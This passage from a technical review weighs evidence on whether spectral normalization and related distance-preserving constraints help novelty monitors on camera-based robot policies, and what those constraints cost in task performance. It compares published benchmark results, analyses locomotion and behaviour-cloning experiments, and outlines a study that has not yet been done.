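| DDU | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Reconstruction loss and density score | 0.790 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

DDU, the method most like a robot's density score, did slightly worse than guessing in the simulator. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat ordinary confidence, but in their simulator results SNGP scored 0.853 and ordinary confidence scored 0.854.

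SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalization, so the constraint alone cannot explain the gap between them. Postels and colleagues attribute the gap to how each method scores uncertainty. SNGP derives its uncertainty from its predictions, while DDU uses only the position of the features, which also contain information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. At dusk, every part of a street looks unfamiliar, including the parts the network still labels correctly. Similarly, a density score would treat a robot's images under a new lamp as unfamiliar even if the robot kept working.

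DDU also did badly at novelty detection in their experiments, scoring 0.663 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, compared with 0.925 for SNGP. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 for DDU on the same pair of datasets, so its performance may depend heavily on the architecture or training settings.

Postels and colleagues then varied the strength of each constraint and measured the effect on rotated handwritten digits. The strength of the reconstruction loss had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the uncertainty score, so a stronger loss tended to give a better score. The correlation was −0.83 for DUQ's gradient penalty and weaker for the two methods with spectral normalization, at 0.61 and 0.43 in absolute value. Postels and colleagues suspect that straight-line distance between images is not meaningful. However, this test used a small fully connected network, apparently without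 the shortcut connections that spectral normalization relies on.

### The argument that small constants cause collapse

Two teams go further and argue that the constraint can make collapse worse. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, base the argument on a theorem about concentration. Let $X$ be a random input whose entries are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\psi$ turn it into a single number while stretching distances by at most $K$. Then

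$$P\big(|\psi(X)-\mathbb{E}\,\psi(X)|>t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2K^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, at most 2.2% of the outputs lie more than 3 from their mean when $K = 1$, or more than 0.3 from it when $K = 0.1$. Franchi and colleagues conclude that a small $K$ packs the features together and increases collapse. Zhang, Das and Kumar repeat the argument in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024).

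The theorem involves only the upper constant, but collapse depends on the lower one. In the worked example, an encoder that outputs $(0.1x_1, 0.1x_2)$ has an upper constant of 0.1 but loses no information, because it shrinks the gap to the novel input and the spread of familiar inputs by the same factor. Encoder $f$ has a larger upper constant, 1, yet discards $x_2$.

The lower constant can never exceed the upper one, so a tight cap on stretching limits how far apart the features can be. This matters for a score with a fixed length scale, such as DUQ's closeness to a reference point. A Mahalanobis score divides by the spread of the training features, so uniform shrinking largely cancels out. With caps of 3 to 6 per layer, the upper constant of a whole network is unlikely to be small anyway.

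Both teams replace the constraint with learned reference points, called prototypes. The network computes its output from the angles between an image's features and each prototype. Both teams add losses meant to spread the prototypes apart and stop the features from relying on only one. LDU, the method of Franchi and colleagues, also trains a small network to predict the size of the main network's error. Because its prototypes do not stand for classes, LDU can handle continuous outputs, and the team applied it to estimating distances from a single camera image.

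Prototypes cannot restore what the encoder has discarded, because two images with identical features have identical similarities to every prototype. The extra losses may lead the encoder to keep more, but Franchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues describe their version, DDAR, as distance-preserving, but their proposition proves only an upper bound, which does not rule out collapse. They list the lack of a deeper theory of feature collapse as a limitation.

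The results are competitive, though the margins are small. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, LDU scored 0.872 with 128 prototypes and 0.813 with 32, while SNGP scored 0.845. On the same pair, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.949 for DDAR, 0.945 for LDU and 0.940 for SNGP. They also found that, on the two-moons problem, LDU remained confident far from the data unless its training included examples of novel inputs.

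### The defence from practice

Defenders of spectral normalization can concede the theorem and cite empirical results, such as the gains Liu and colleagues measured on image classifiers. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe SNGP's features as approximately distance-preserving.

SNGP also does well on data where input distance is clearly meaningful. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 13 datasets from real tables of measurements and simulated outcomes, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty. Of 17 methods, the two that came closest were SNGP and a Gaussian process applied directly to the measurements, with no encoder. The Gaussian process's result suggests that plain input distance works well for such data. This is encouraging for the part of a policy that encodes joint angles, but a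 camera image is a very different kind of input.

Two recent image experiments tested the constraint more directly. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) added spectral normalization and a shortcut to a small network trained on half of the CIFAR-10 classes. This improved detection of images of house numbers by ensembles trained with class labels. However, a score computed from the features without labels still rated house numbers as more familiar than the training classes. A robot's density score also uses no class labels, although its formula is different.

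Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether an earlier layer of an ordinary network could do what spectral normalization does. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they measured the share of feature variation that lies within classes rather than between them. This share dropped below 20% well before the last layer without spectral normalization, but only at the end with it. An engineer could therefore train the network without spectral normalization and take the monitor's features from before the drop. When they did this with VGG-16, which has no shortcut connections, the score for separating digits from clothing rose from 0.93 to 1.00.

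Reading features from an earlier layer would suit a VLA that is too expensive to retrain. But Jimenez and Katzfuss use class labels to choose the layer, and policies don't have these labels. Their test also measures spread within classes, which is a measure of neural collapse, so a layer could pass it and still map a bare table and a table with a cable on it to the same features.

The table collects the direct comparisons from these works, all on the scale where 0.5 is guessing.

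| Test | Familiar images | Novel images | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, cap of 3 | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.956 | 0.941 |
| Smith and colleagues, cap of 3 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.897 |
| Franchi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.803 | 0.840 |
| Franchi and colleagues | simulated streets | unfamiliar objects | 0.862 | 0.842 |
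| Jimenez and Katzfuss | digits | clothing | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, shortcut also added | half of CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.544 | 0.628 |

The constraint helped most where the ordinary network was weak, and made little difference or slightly lowered the score where that network already scored above 0.9. It did not help on the street scenes, which are the closest to a robot's view, although Franchi and colleagues scored novelty there by the network's confidence rather than by feature density. The constraint therefore improves detection for some networks and datasets, but these results do not establish that it would improve a monitor on a camera-based policy.

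### Measuring distance in a pretrained network

If pixels are the wrong place to measure distance, a network pretrained on many images may be a better one. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does this for driving scenes with DINOv2. It compares a feature vector $x$ with the mean $\mu_k$ of each familiar class and takes the smallest value of

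$$1-\frac{x\cdot\mu_k}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\mu_k\rVert}.$$

This cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors, on the grounds that DINOv2 encodes meaning mainly in direction. The same work avoids density estimates as unreliable with so many dimensions. It uses the distance to study how another detector behaves on unfamiliar features, so it does not show how well the distance alone detects novelty.

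Distance in a pretrained network's features could rank the cable as a bigger change than the lamp, but only if the network responds more to objects than to lighting. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a pretrained DINOv2 detected nearly all images from other domains but missed most of those from omitted classes. An unfamiliar object on a familiar bench may be more like an image from an omitted class.

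Spectral normalization can preserve distances between pretrained features only if the constrained layers take those features as input. The number of dimensions may then no longer be an obstacle, since 512 features can hold a summary vector of 384 numbers, though not DINOv2's features for every patch. But if the robot already runs the pretrained network, a monitor can score its features directly, without constraining the policy.

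## What the constraints cost in task performance

Spectral normalization gives a monitor modest and uneven gains on images, so an engineer has to weigh them against the harm to the policy. A constraint can lower the policy's success rate in scenes like the demonstrations or under unfamiliar conditions, or make the policy slower to train and run. The harm also depends on whether the engineer enforces the upper bound of the bi-Lipschitz inequality, which limits how much the encoder stretches distances, or the lower bound, which limits how much it shrinks them.

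Nearly all the robot experiments test only an upper bound because they aim for smoothness. Distance awareness also needs a lower bound.

### How steeply a policy must respond

Suppose two observations are 0.01 apart and the expert's actions for them are −1 and +1, which are 2 apart. To match the expert on both, the policy must stretch the distance between the observations by a factor of 200. If the whole policy can stretch distances by a factor of at most 2.6, its two actions can differ by at most 0.026, and the best compromise misses each of the expert's actions by 0.987.

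If the same cap applies only to the encoder, ten residual layers with each learned correction capped at 0.1 can stretch distances by a factor of at most 2.6. The features can then be up to 0.026 apart, and the action head has to supply the remaining factor of about 77. Three layers that each stretch distances by 4.3 would be enough. Constraining only the encoder therefore reduces task performance less than constraining the whole policy. The monitor works equally well either way because it uses the features before the action head stretches them.

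Policies need such steep responses near contact. A gripper should stay open just above a cup and close once it reaches the cup, although the two camera images are almost the same. Policies also need steep responses where the robot has to commit to one of two plans. For example, one demonstrator may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right in nearly identical scenes. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Much Ado About Noising* that demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of possible observations, so two conflicting actions rarely belong to exactly the same observation. A policy can fit both actions by changing its output sharply between the two observations.

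Many VLAs compute an action by refining noise over several steps, but these extra steps do not remove the need for a steep network. Pan and colleagues proved this for cases where the actions for each observation cluster around a single value. If the network that computes each step responds to the observation by a factor of at most $L$, the finished policy responds by at most

$$L\sqrt{1+1/\kappa}.$$

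If the actions are normally distributed, $1/\kappa$ is their variance. With a variance of 1, the refinement contributes a factor of at most 1.41, so the network in the action head would still have to supply a factor of about 54 to reach 77.

All these factors depend on the units of the observations and actions. Measuring observations in millimetres instead of centimetres makes every distance between them ten times as large and the required factor a tenth as large. A cap of 2 in one experiment is therefore not comparable with a cap of 50 in another.

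The caps that engineers use on image encoders are too loose for the upper bound to reduce task performance much. With a cap of 3 on each correction, ten residual layers can stretch a distance about a million-fold, so the cap does not prevent the policy from representing a 200-fold response, though it may still affect training.

### What the lower bound adds to the cost

A lower bound helps the policy near contact because it stops the encoder from giving identical features to two observations that need different actions, which no action head could then separate. With ten layers capped at 0.1, observations 0.01 apart keep features at least 0.0035 apart. In this worst case, the action head has to amplify the difference by a factor of about 570.

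The lower bound hurts task performance because it makes the encoder also keep differences that don't matter to the task. Suppose a new table colour moves the observation by 10. The features then move by at least 3.5, while the features of the two observations near contact are at most 0.026 apart. The action head has to respond strongly to the small difference and ignore one at least 130 times as large. It can do so if the two differences lie in different directions, but it learns to ignore colour only if colour varied in the demonstrations. The lower bound should therefore reduce performance mainly under unfamiliar conditions, as it did with encoder $g$ in the worked example.

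No robot experiment discussed here measures this cost directly. The evidence on upper bounds is much better.

### How steep trained manipulation policies are

Pan and colleagues estimated how strongly ordinary, unconstrained policies respond to small changes. They chose 100 moments in the demonstrations where the right action was most ambiguous. At each moment, they made 64 small random changes to the expert's action, running the simulator for one step after each change and recording the policy's next action. They divided the change in the policy's action by the size of the change to the expert's action, then averaged the largest ratio from each moment. "Regression" policies compute an action in one pass, while "flow" policies start with noise and refine it into an action.

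| Task | Input | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | object and robot positions | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Push a T-shaped block | images | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen chores | object and robot positions | 14.07 | 12.43 |
| Hang a tool on a frame | object and robot positions | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| Hang a tool on a frame | images | 1.65 | 1.37 |

Pan and colleagues call these values Lipschitz constants, a term that usually means the largest factor by which a function stretches distances. But they divided by the change in the expert's action, not by the resulting change in the observation. If changing the action by 1 moves the observation by only 0.05, a ratio of 14 means that the policy stretched the distance between observations 280-fold. Sixty-four random alterations can also miss the steepest direction, and averaging hides the steepest moments. The low values for the other tasks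 therefore do not show that a cap of 2.6 would be harmless.

The kitchen policies had by far the highest ratios of any task. Each kitchen demonstration completes four chores in an arbitrary order, so similar scenes can require quite different next moves, which fits the argument about switching points. Tool hanging had low ratios even though it requires very precise positioning, so a precise task doesn't necessarily need a steep response by this measure.

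The flow policies were less steep than the regression policies, with lower ratios in every row. On the tool task, with positions as input, they succeeded in 78% of runs, compared with 58% for regression. These results do not show that adding a constraint would raise success, because the differences in ratio on that task were small compared with their spread and nobody had made the flow policies smoother on purpose.

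### Spectral normalization for walking robots

Spectral normalization entered robot control through reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error. Papers cited in *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) used it to stabilize training as early as 2021. Reinforcement learning often trains a network to estimate future reward partly from its own earlier estimates, so errors can compound. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that a cap on the network's response limits this growth. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) tested spectral normalization for the same purpose on two collections of simulated control tasks. This work shows that capped networks can learn control, but provides little evidence about whether they can recognize unfamiliar inputs.

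*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) used the cap to stop a robot from shaking. Policies trained in simulation often learn to change motor torques more abruptly than real motors can. The robot, TOCABI, is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms. Its policy receives 49 numbers, such as joint positions and speeds, and sets the torques of 12 leg joints 250 times a second.

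They divided each layer's weights by their largest singular value, then multiplied the final layer's weights by 0.2. The policy can therefore multiply the distance between two inputs by at most 0.2. The network has no shortcut connections, so nothing limits how much it can shrink distances. The table compares this policy with an unconstrained one, one trained with extra rewards for smooth motion, and one trained with a gradient penalty. The tracking error is the squared difference between the commanded and actual speeds, so lower is better.

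| Training method | Simulation: change in torque | Simulation: tracking error | Real robot, forward: error | Real robot, turning: error | Real robot, both: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 27.4 | 0.0037 | failed | failed | failed |
| Smoothness rewards | 18.3 | 0.0040 | 0.0181 | 0.0120 | 0.0229 |
| Gradient penalty | 9.8 | 0.0042 | 0.0155 | 0.0062 | 0.0373 |
| Spectral normalization | 9.3 | 0.0039 | 0.0315 | 0.0154 | 0.0550 |

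In simulation, the familiar condition, spectral normalization cut the change in torque by two-thirds with almost no loss of tracking accuracy. On the real robot, the unfamiliar condition, the unconstrained policy vibrated and could not walk. The constrained policy walked, but it followed commands less accurately than with either of the other smoothing methods. In the last test, the command was to move forward at 0.1 metres per second while turning at 0.2 radians per second. A robot standing still would have an error of 0.05, slightly lower than the policy's 0.055. Some of the policy's error may come from the ordinary sway of walking, and each test lasted only five seconds.

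Shin and colleagues also varied the final factor. With 1.0, the simulated tracking error was slightly lower than with 0.2, at 0.0035, but the torque changed more than twice as much. With 0.1, the policy failed to learn. An engineer who tightens the cap may therefore see little loss in performance until training abruptly fails.

### Limits on stiffness

In *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, He and Nakamura (2026) aimed to make a humanoid give way when pushed. They penalized one policy whenever its response exceeded a factor of 2.0. They found that this was close to the lowest workable limit, since tighter limits made the robot unstable.

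He and Nakamura compared the policies in 1,024 simulations with random walking commands, after the basic tracking rewards had become very similar. The penalty reduced average energy use from 7.58 to 5.09 and action jitter by about 15%, but jitter in the joint speeds rose by about 4%. Energy use varied widely, with standard deviations of 10.7 and 4.8, respectively. They had cut the usual smoothness rewards to a tenth of their normal weight, which probably made the unconstrained policy shakier than one an engineer would deploy.

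Their main method limits stiffness instead of the policy's response, and it can require the policy to respond more. In this robot, a simple controller pulls each joint towards a target that the policy sets. For a single joint, the combined stiffness is

$$K_p(1-\alpha J),$$

where $K_p$ is the controller's own stiffness, $J$ is the policy's response to the joint's position, and $\alpha = 0.25$ scales the policy's output. A policy that ignores the joint's position has $J = 0$ and leaves the stiffness at $K_p$. To halve the stiffness, $J$ has to reach 2, so that the target moves along with the joint.

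On the real robot, this method cut the time a hand took to settle from 2.4 to 1.2 seconds after a falling 2.5-kilogram weight jerked it. It also roughly halved the body's rotation while the robot stepped on foam pads. Of the experiments on whole policies, this one comes closest to enforcing a minimum response. But the minimum applies to how strongly actions respond to joint positions, and a monitor needs a minimum for how strongly features respond to unfamiliar scenes.

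### Behaviour cloning with a global limit

The humanoid policies learned from rewards, whereas *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an upper bound in behaviour cloning, the method used to train most policies that have novelty monitors. Wu, Jin and colleagues recorded 100 runs from an expert policy in each of four simulated environments and trained new policies to copy them. The inputs were physical measurements such as joint angles, not images.

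They did not use spectral normalization. Each layer has a trainable limit on the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix, and the product of these limits bounds the response of the whole policy. The training loss includes the penalty

$$\lambda\,\max\Big(\prod_i \ell_i - L,\; 0\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the limit for layer $i$ and $L$ is the target. Once the product falls to $L$, the penalty disappears and the policy can use all the steepness that remains.

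The table gives average rewards with clean observations, with random noise and with the most damaging noise that Wu and colleagues tried.

| Environment and target $L$ | Clean: ordinary | Clean: limited | Random noise: ordinary | Random noise: limited | Worst noise: ordinary | Worst noise: limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 2,087 | 2,647 | 889 | 1,094 |
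| Two-legged walker, 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 4,370 | 4,368 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 5,244 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| Pole balanced on a cart, 10 | 483 | 473 | 480 | 474 | 186 | 207 |

With well-chosen targets, the limit reduced the clean reward by 0.2% to 2.1%, which is small compared with the variation between runs. It raised the reward under the worst noise by 11% to 63%. When Wu and colleagues set $L$ too low, the policy coped with noise but performed worse without it, as the stretching argument predicts. They tested the best-scoring snapshot from each training run, which may understate the loss. On a real robot, an engineer would have to run many snapshots to find the best one.

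The method comes with a guarantee that is much weaker than these results. For a policy that chooses among actions at random, the worst possible loss of reward from noise of size $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,L_\pi\,\epsilon,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $L_\pi$ is the policy's bound, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $L_\pi=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the guarantee allows a loss of 10,000, but the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The case for the limit therefore rests on the measured rewards.

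Noise is also a different kind of unfamiliar condition from a new obstacle, because it doesn't change the correct action. A policy should therefore respond to it as little as possible. Smoothness limits how strongly the policy responds to changes in its input, which helps with noise but could also hide an obstacle.

### Why the method of capping matters

In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained policies to swing up a pendulum and to play the video game Pong. Policies with smaller Lipschitz bounds withstood noise and deliberate attacks better, but enforcing the bounds with spectral normalization severely reduced performance when there were no disturbances. A newer design, the Sandwich layer, could make policies more robust without this loss.

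They attribute the difference to overly conservative spectral normalization. It caps each layer separately, and the product of the caps can be far above the most that the whole network can amplify a change in its input. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two numbers and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 1, so the calculated bound is 1, but together they shrink both numbers to a tenth. If the application requires a bound of 1, this network uses only a tenth of the response it is allowed. Part of the performance loss attributed to smoothness may therefore come from a crude way of enforcing it.

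### Constraining only the encoder

*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied spectral normalization to an encoder and left the rest of the policy unconstrained, which is the arrangement a monitor would need. The simulated robots had to keep walking when their physical properties changed, such as when their joints became stiffer. The encoder receives a recent history of the robot's states and actions, typically 50 steps, and summarizes how the body is behaving. The policy then chooses an action from this summary and the current state.

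Their own method uses a contrastive loss whose matching pairs are histories recorded with the same physical properties. They compared it with spectral normalization on two robots. The table also includes a version with neither, the nearest unconstrained comparison, but its figures come from separate tests in the same work.

| Robot and condition | Neither | Spectral normalization | Contrastive loss |
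|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, familiar properties | 2,462 | 4,384 | 4,884 |
| Walker, low joint damping | 4,733 | 4,646 | 5,342 |
| Walker, high joint damping | 4,708 | 4,677 | 5,349 |
| Walker, properties change during the run | 4,673 | 4,661 | 5,293 |
| Walker, one joint stops working | 238 | 335 | 952 |
| Ant, familiar properties | 2,888 | 5,538 | 5,184 |
| Ant, low joint damping | 3,629 | 3,329 | 4,797 |
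| Ant, high joint damping | 3,602 | 2,612 | 4,789 |
| Ant, properties change during the run | 3,087 | 2,969 | 3,462 |
| Ant, one joint stops working | 729 | 248 | 1,003 |

Spectral normalization seemed to improve performance a great deal under familiar conditions, but the size of that gain is doubtful because the unconstrained walker scored 4,749 in another test with ordinary damping. Under unfamiliar conditions, the constraint made little difference to the walker's reward, apart from a small gain when a joint failed. It lowered the ant's reward in all four tests, by 4% to 66%.

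Xu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the weak results to spectral normalization making the encoder smooth without organizing its features. This agrees with the theory of feature collapse, since the contrastive loss also pushes features apart, which an upper bound does not do. They did not measure novelty detection, so the experiment does not show whether collapse caused the lost reward.

They also state that spectral normalization keeps their measure of the encoder's steepness at or below 1. That measure is the difference between the average features of two sets of histories, relative to how little the sets overlap. It does not account for how far apart the histories are. If two sets do not overlap and lie 10 apart, an encoder that preserves distances exactly has a steepness of 10. The claimed limit therefore holds only if no two histories are more than 1 apart.

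The constraint reduces performance only slightly under familiar conditions, but the loss may be larger with a camera encoder. This policy receives the current state directly rather than through the encoder, so the constraint cannot slow the robot's reaction to a stumble. A policy that acts on camera images usually receives them only through the encoder.

The contrastive loss had mixed results on a third robot, the fast-running HalfCheetah. The method with this loss scored 5,799 under familiar conditions, compared with 6,635 for a rival method that learns to infer the physical properties. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that smoothness suppressed the sudden, forceful movements this robot needs. But without the loss, their method scored only 5,128, so something other than smoothness probably explains much of the gap.

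### Training and running time

Spectral normalization itself adds little overhead. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, it used 12.1 gigabytes of graphics memory, about the same as unconstrained training, while the gradient penalty used 19.0. With the memory saved, they could run twice as many simulations in parallel. After training, an engineer can store the rescaled weights, so the constraint need not slow the robot down. However, Liu and colleagues found that SNGP as a whole runs somewhat slower than an ordinary network.

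The constraints add settings that take time to tune. *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (2024) lists five that SNGP adds, including the cap and the number of power iterations. Shin and colleagues needed four to five hours to train one walking policy, so comparing four values of a single setting, with three training runs for each, would take 48 to 60 hours. They also warn that each new task or environment can require fresh tuning.

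For a VLA, the main difficulty would be retraining. Putting a cap on its pretrained layers changes what they compute, and further training would have to restore the lost performance, perhaps with far less data than the original training used.

An engineer can avoid these losses in task performance by constraining the monitor instead of the policy. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) applies spectral normalization to a separate network that judges whether an action is safe. Collecting runs took two hours, training the network took another 45 minutes, and the network needs 2.8 milliseconds per step. It performed worse when the bound on its response was below 2 or above 3, but a badly chosen bound degrades the monitor without making the policy clumsier.

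### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to add an SNGP-type constraint to a policy acting on camera images and report both task success and novelty detection. The closest work is on trajectory prediction, which forecasts movements but does not control a robot. Evidence of the constraint's effect on detection therefore comes from image classifiers, while evidence of how an upper bound affects performance comes from control policies that mostly receive physical measurements.

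A suitable experiment would train several policies on the same demonstrations with the same kind of action head. Four encoders would separate the effects of the two bounds: one with neither shortcuts nor spectral normalization, one with shortcuts only, one with spectral normalization only, and one with both. With a cap below 1, only the encoder with both also limits shrinking, up to the first layer that reduces the number of dimensions. A fifth encoder, with shortcuts and a cap of 3, would test the setup engineers usually use. Capping the action head as well would measure how much further task performance drops when the whole policy is constrained.

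The test scenes could come from *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which takes a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks and varies the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instructions, the lighting, the background textures and the sensor noise. Changing the instructions would be of little use here, because the constraint concerns the camera images, and Fei and colleagues found that VLAs tend to ignore the wording. The new textures would test whether the policy can ignore a harmless change. To test whether the monitor can detect a dangerous one, the experiment would also need an obstacle in the gripper's path that appeared in no demonstration.

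For each policy, the researchers would report success in familiar scenes and under each kind of change, along with training time and the time needed for each action. They would compute the same density score from every encoder, calibrate it on successful runs in familiar scenes, and count alarms separately for failed and successful runs. They would use a score from an unconstrained pretrained network to confirm that the images were novel. To check whether the constraint had changed the encoder as intended, they would measure feature distances between images with and without the obstacle, and between images from just before and just after contact.

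The pattern of failures would help identify the cause. If a capped policy mostly fails while grasping or inserting objects, even in familiar scenes, the upper bound is probably the cause. If it fails only when the lighting or textures change, the action head is probably responding to information that an unconstrained encoder would have discarded. The comparison should also include the alternatives, since alignment with a teacher and neural-collapse pretraining have already made image-based policies more successful, and InFeR's bottleneck requires retraining, as spectral normalization does.

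Such a study needs far more runs than most robot experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 90% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 690 runs of each policy. They would also have to train each policy several times, because the success rates of two policies trained with identical settings can differ by more than five percentage points. This is practical in simulation, and a smaller set of real-robot runs could then check the main result.
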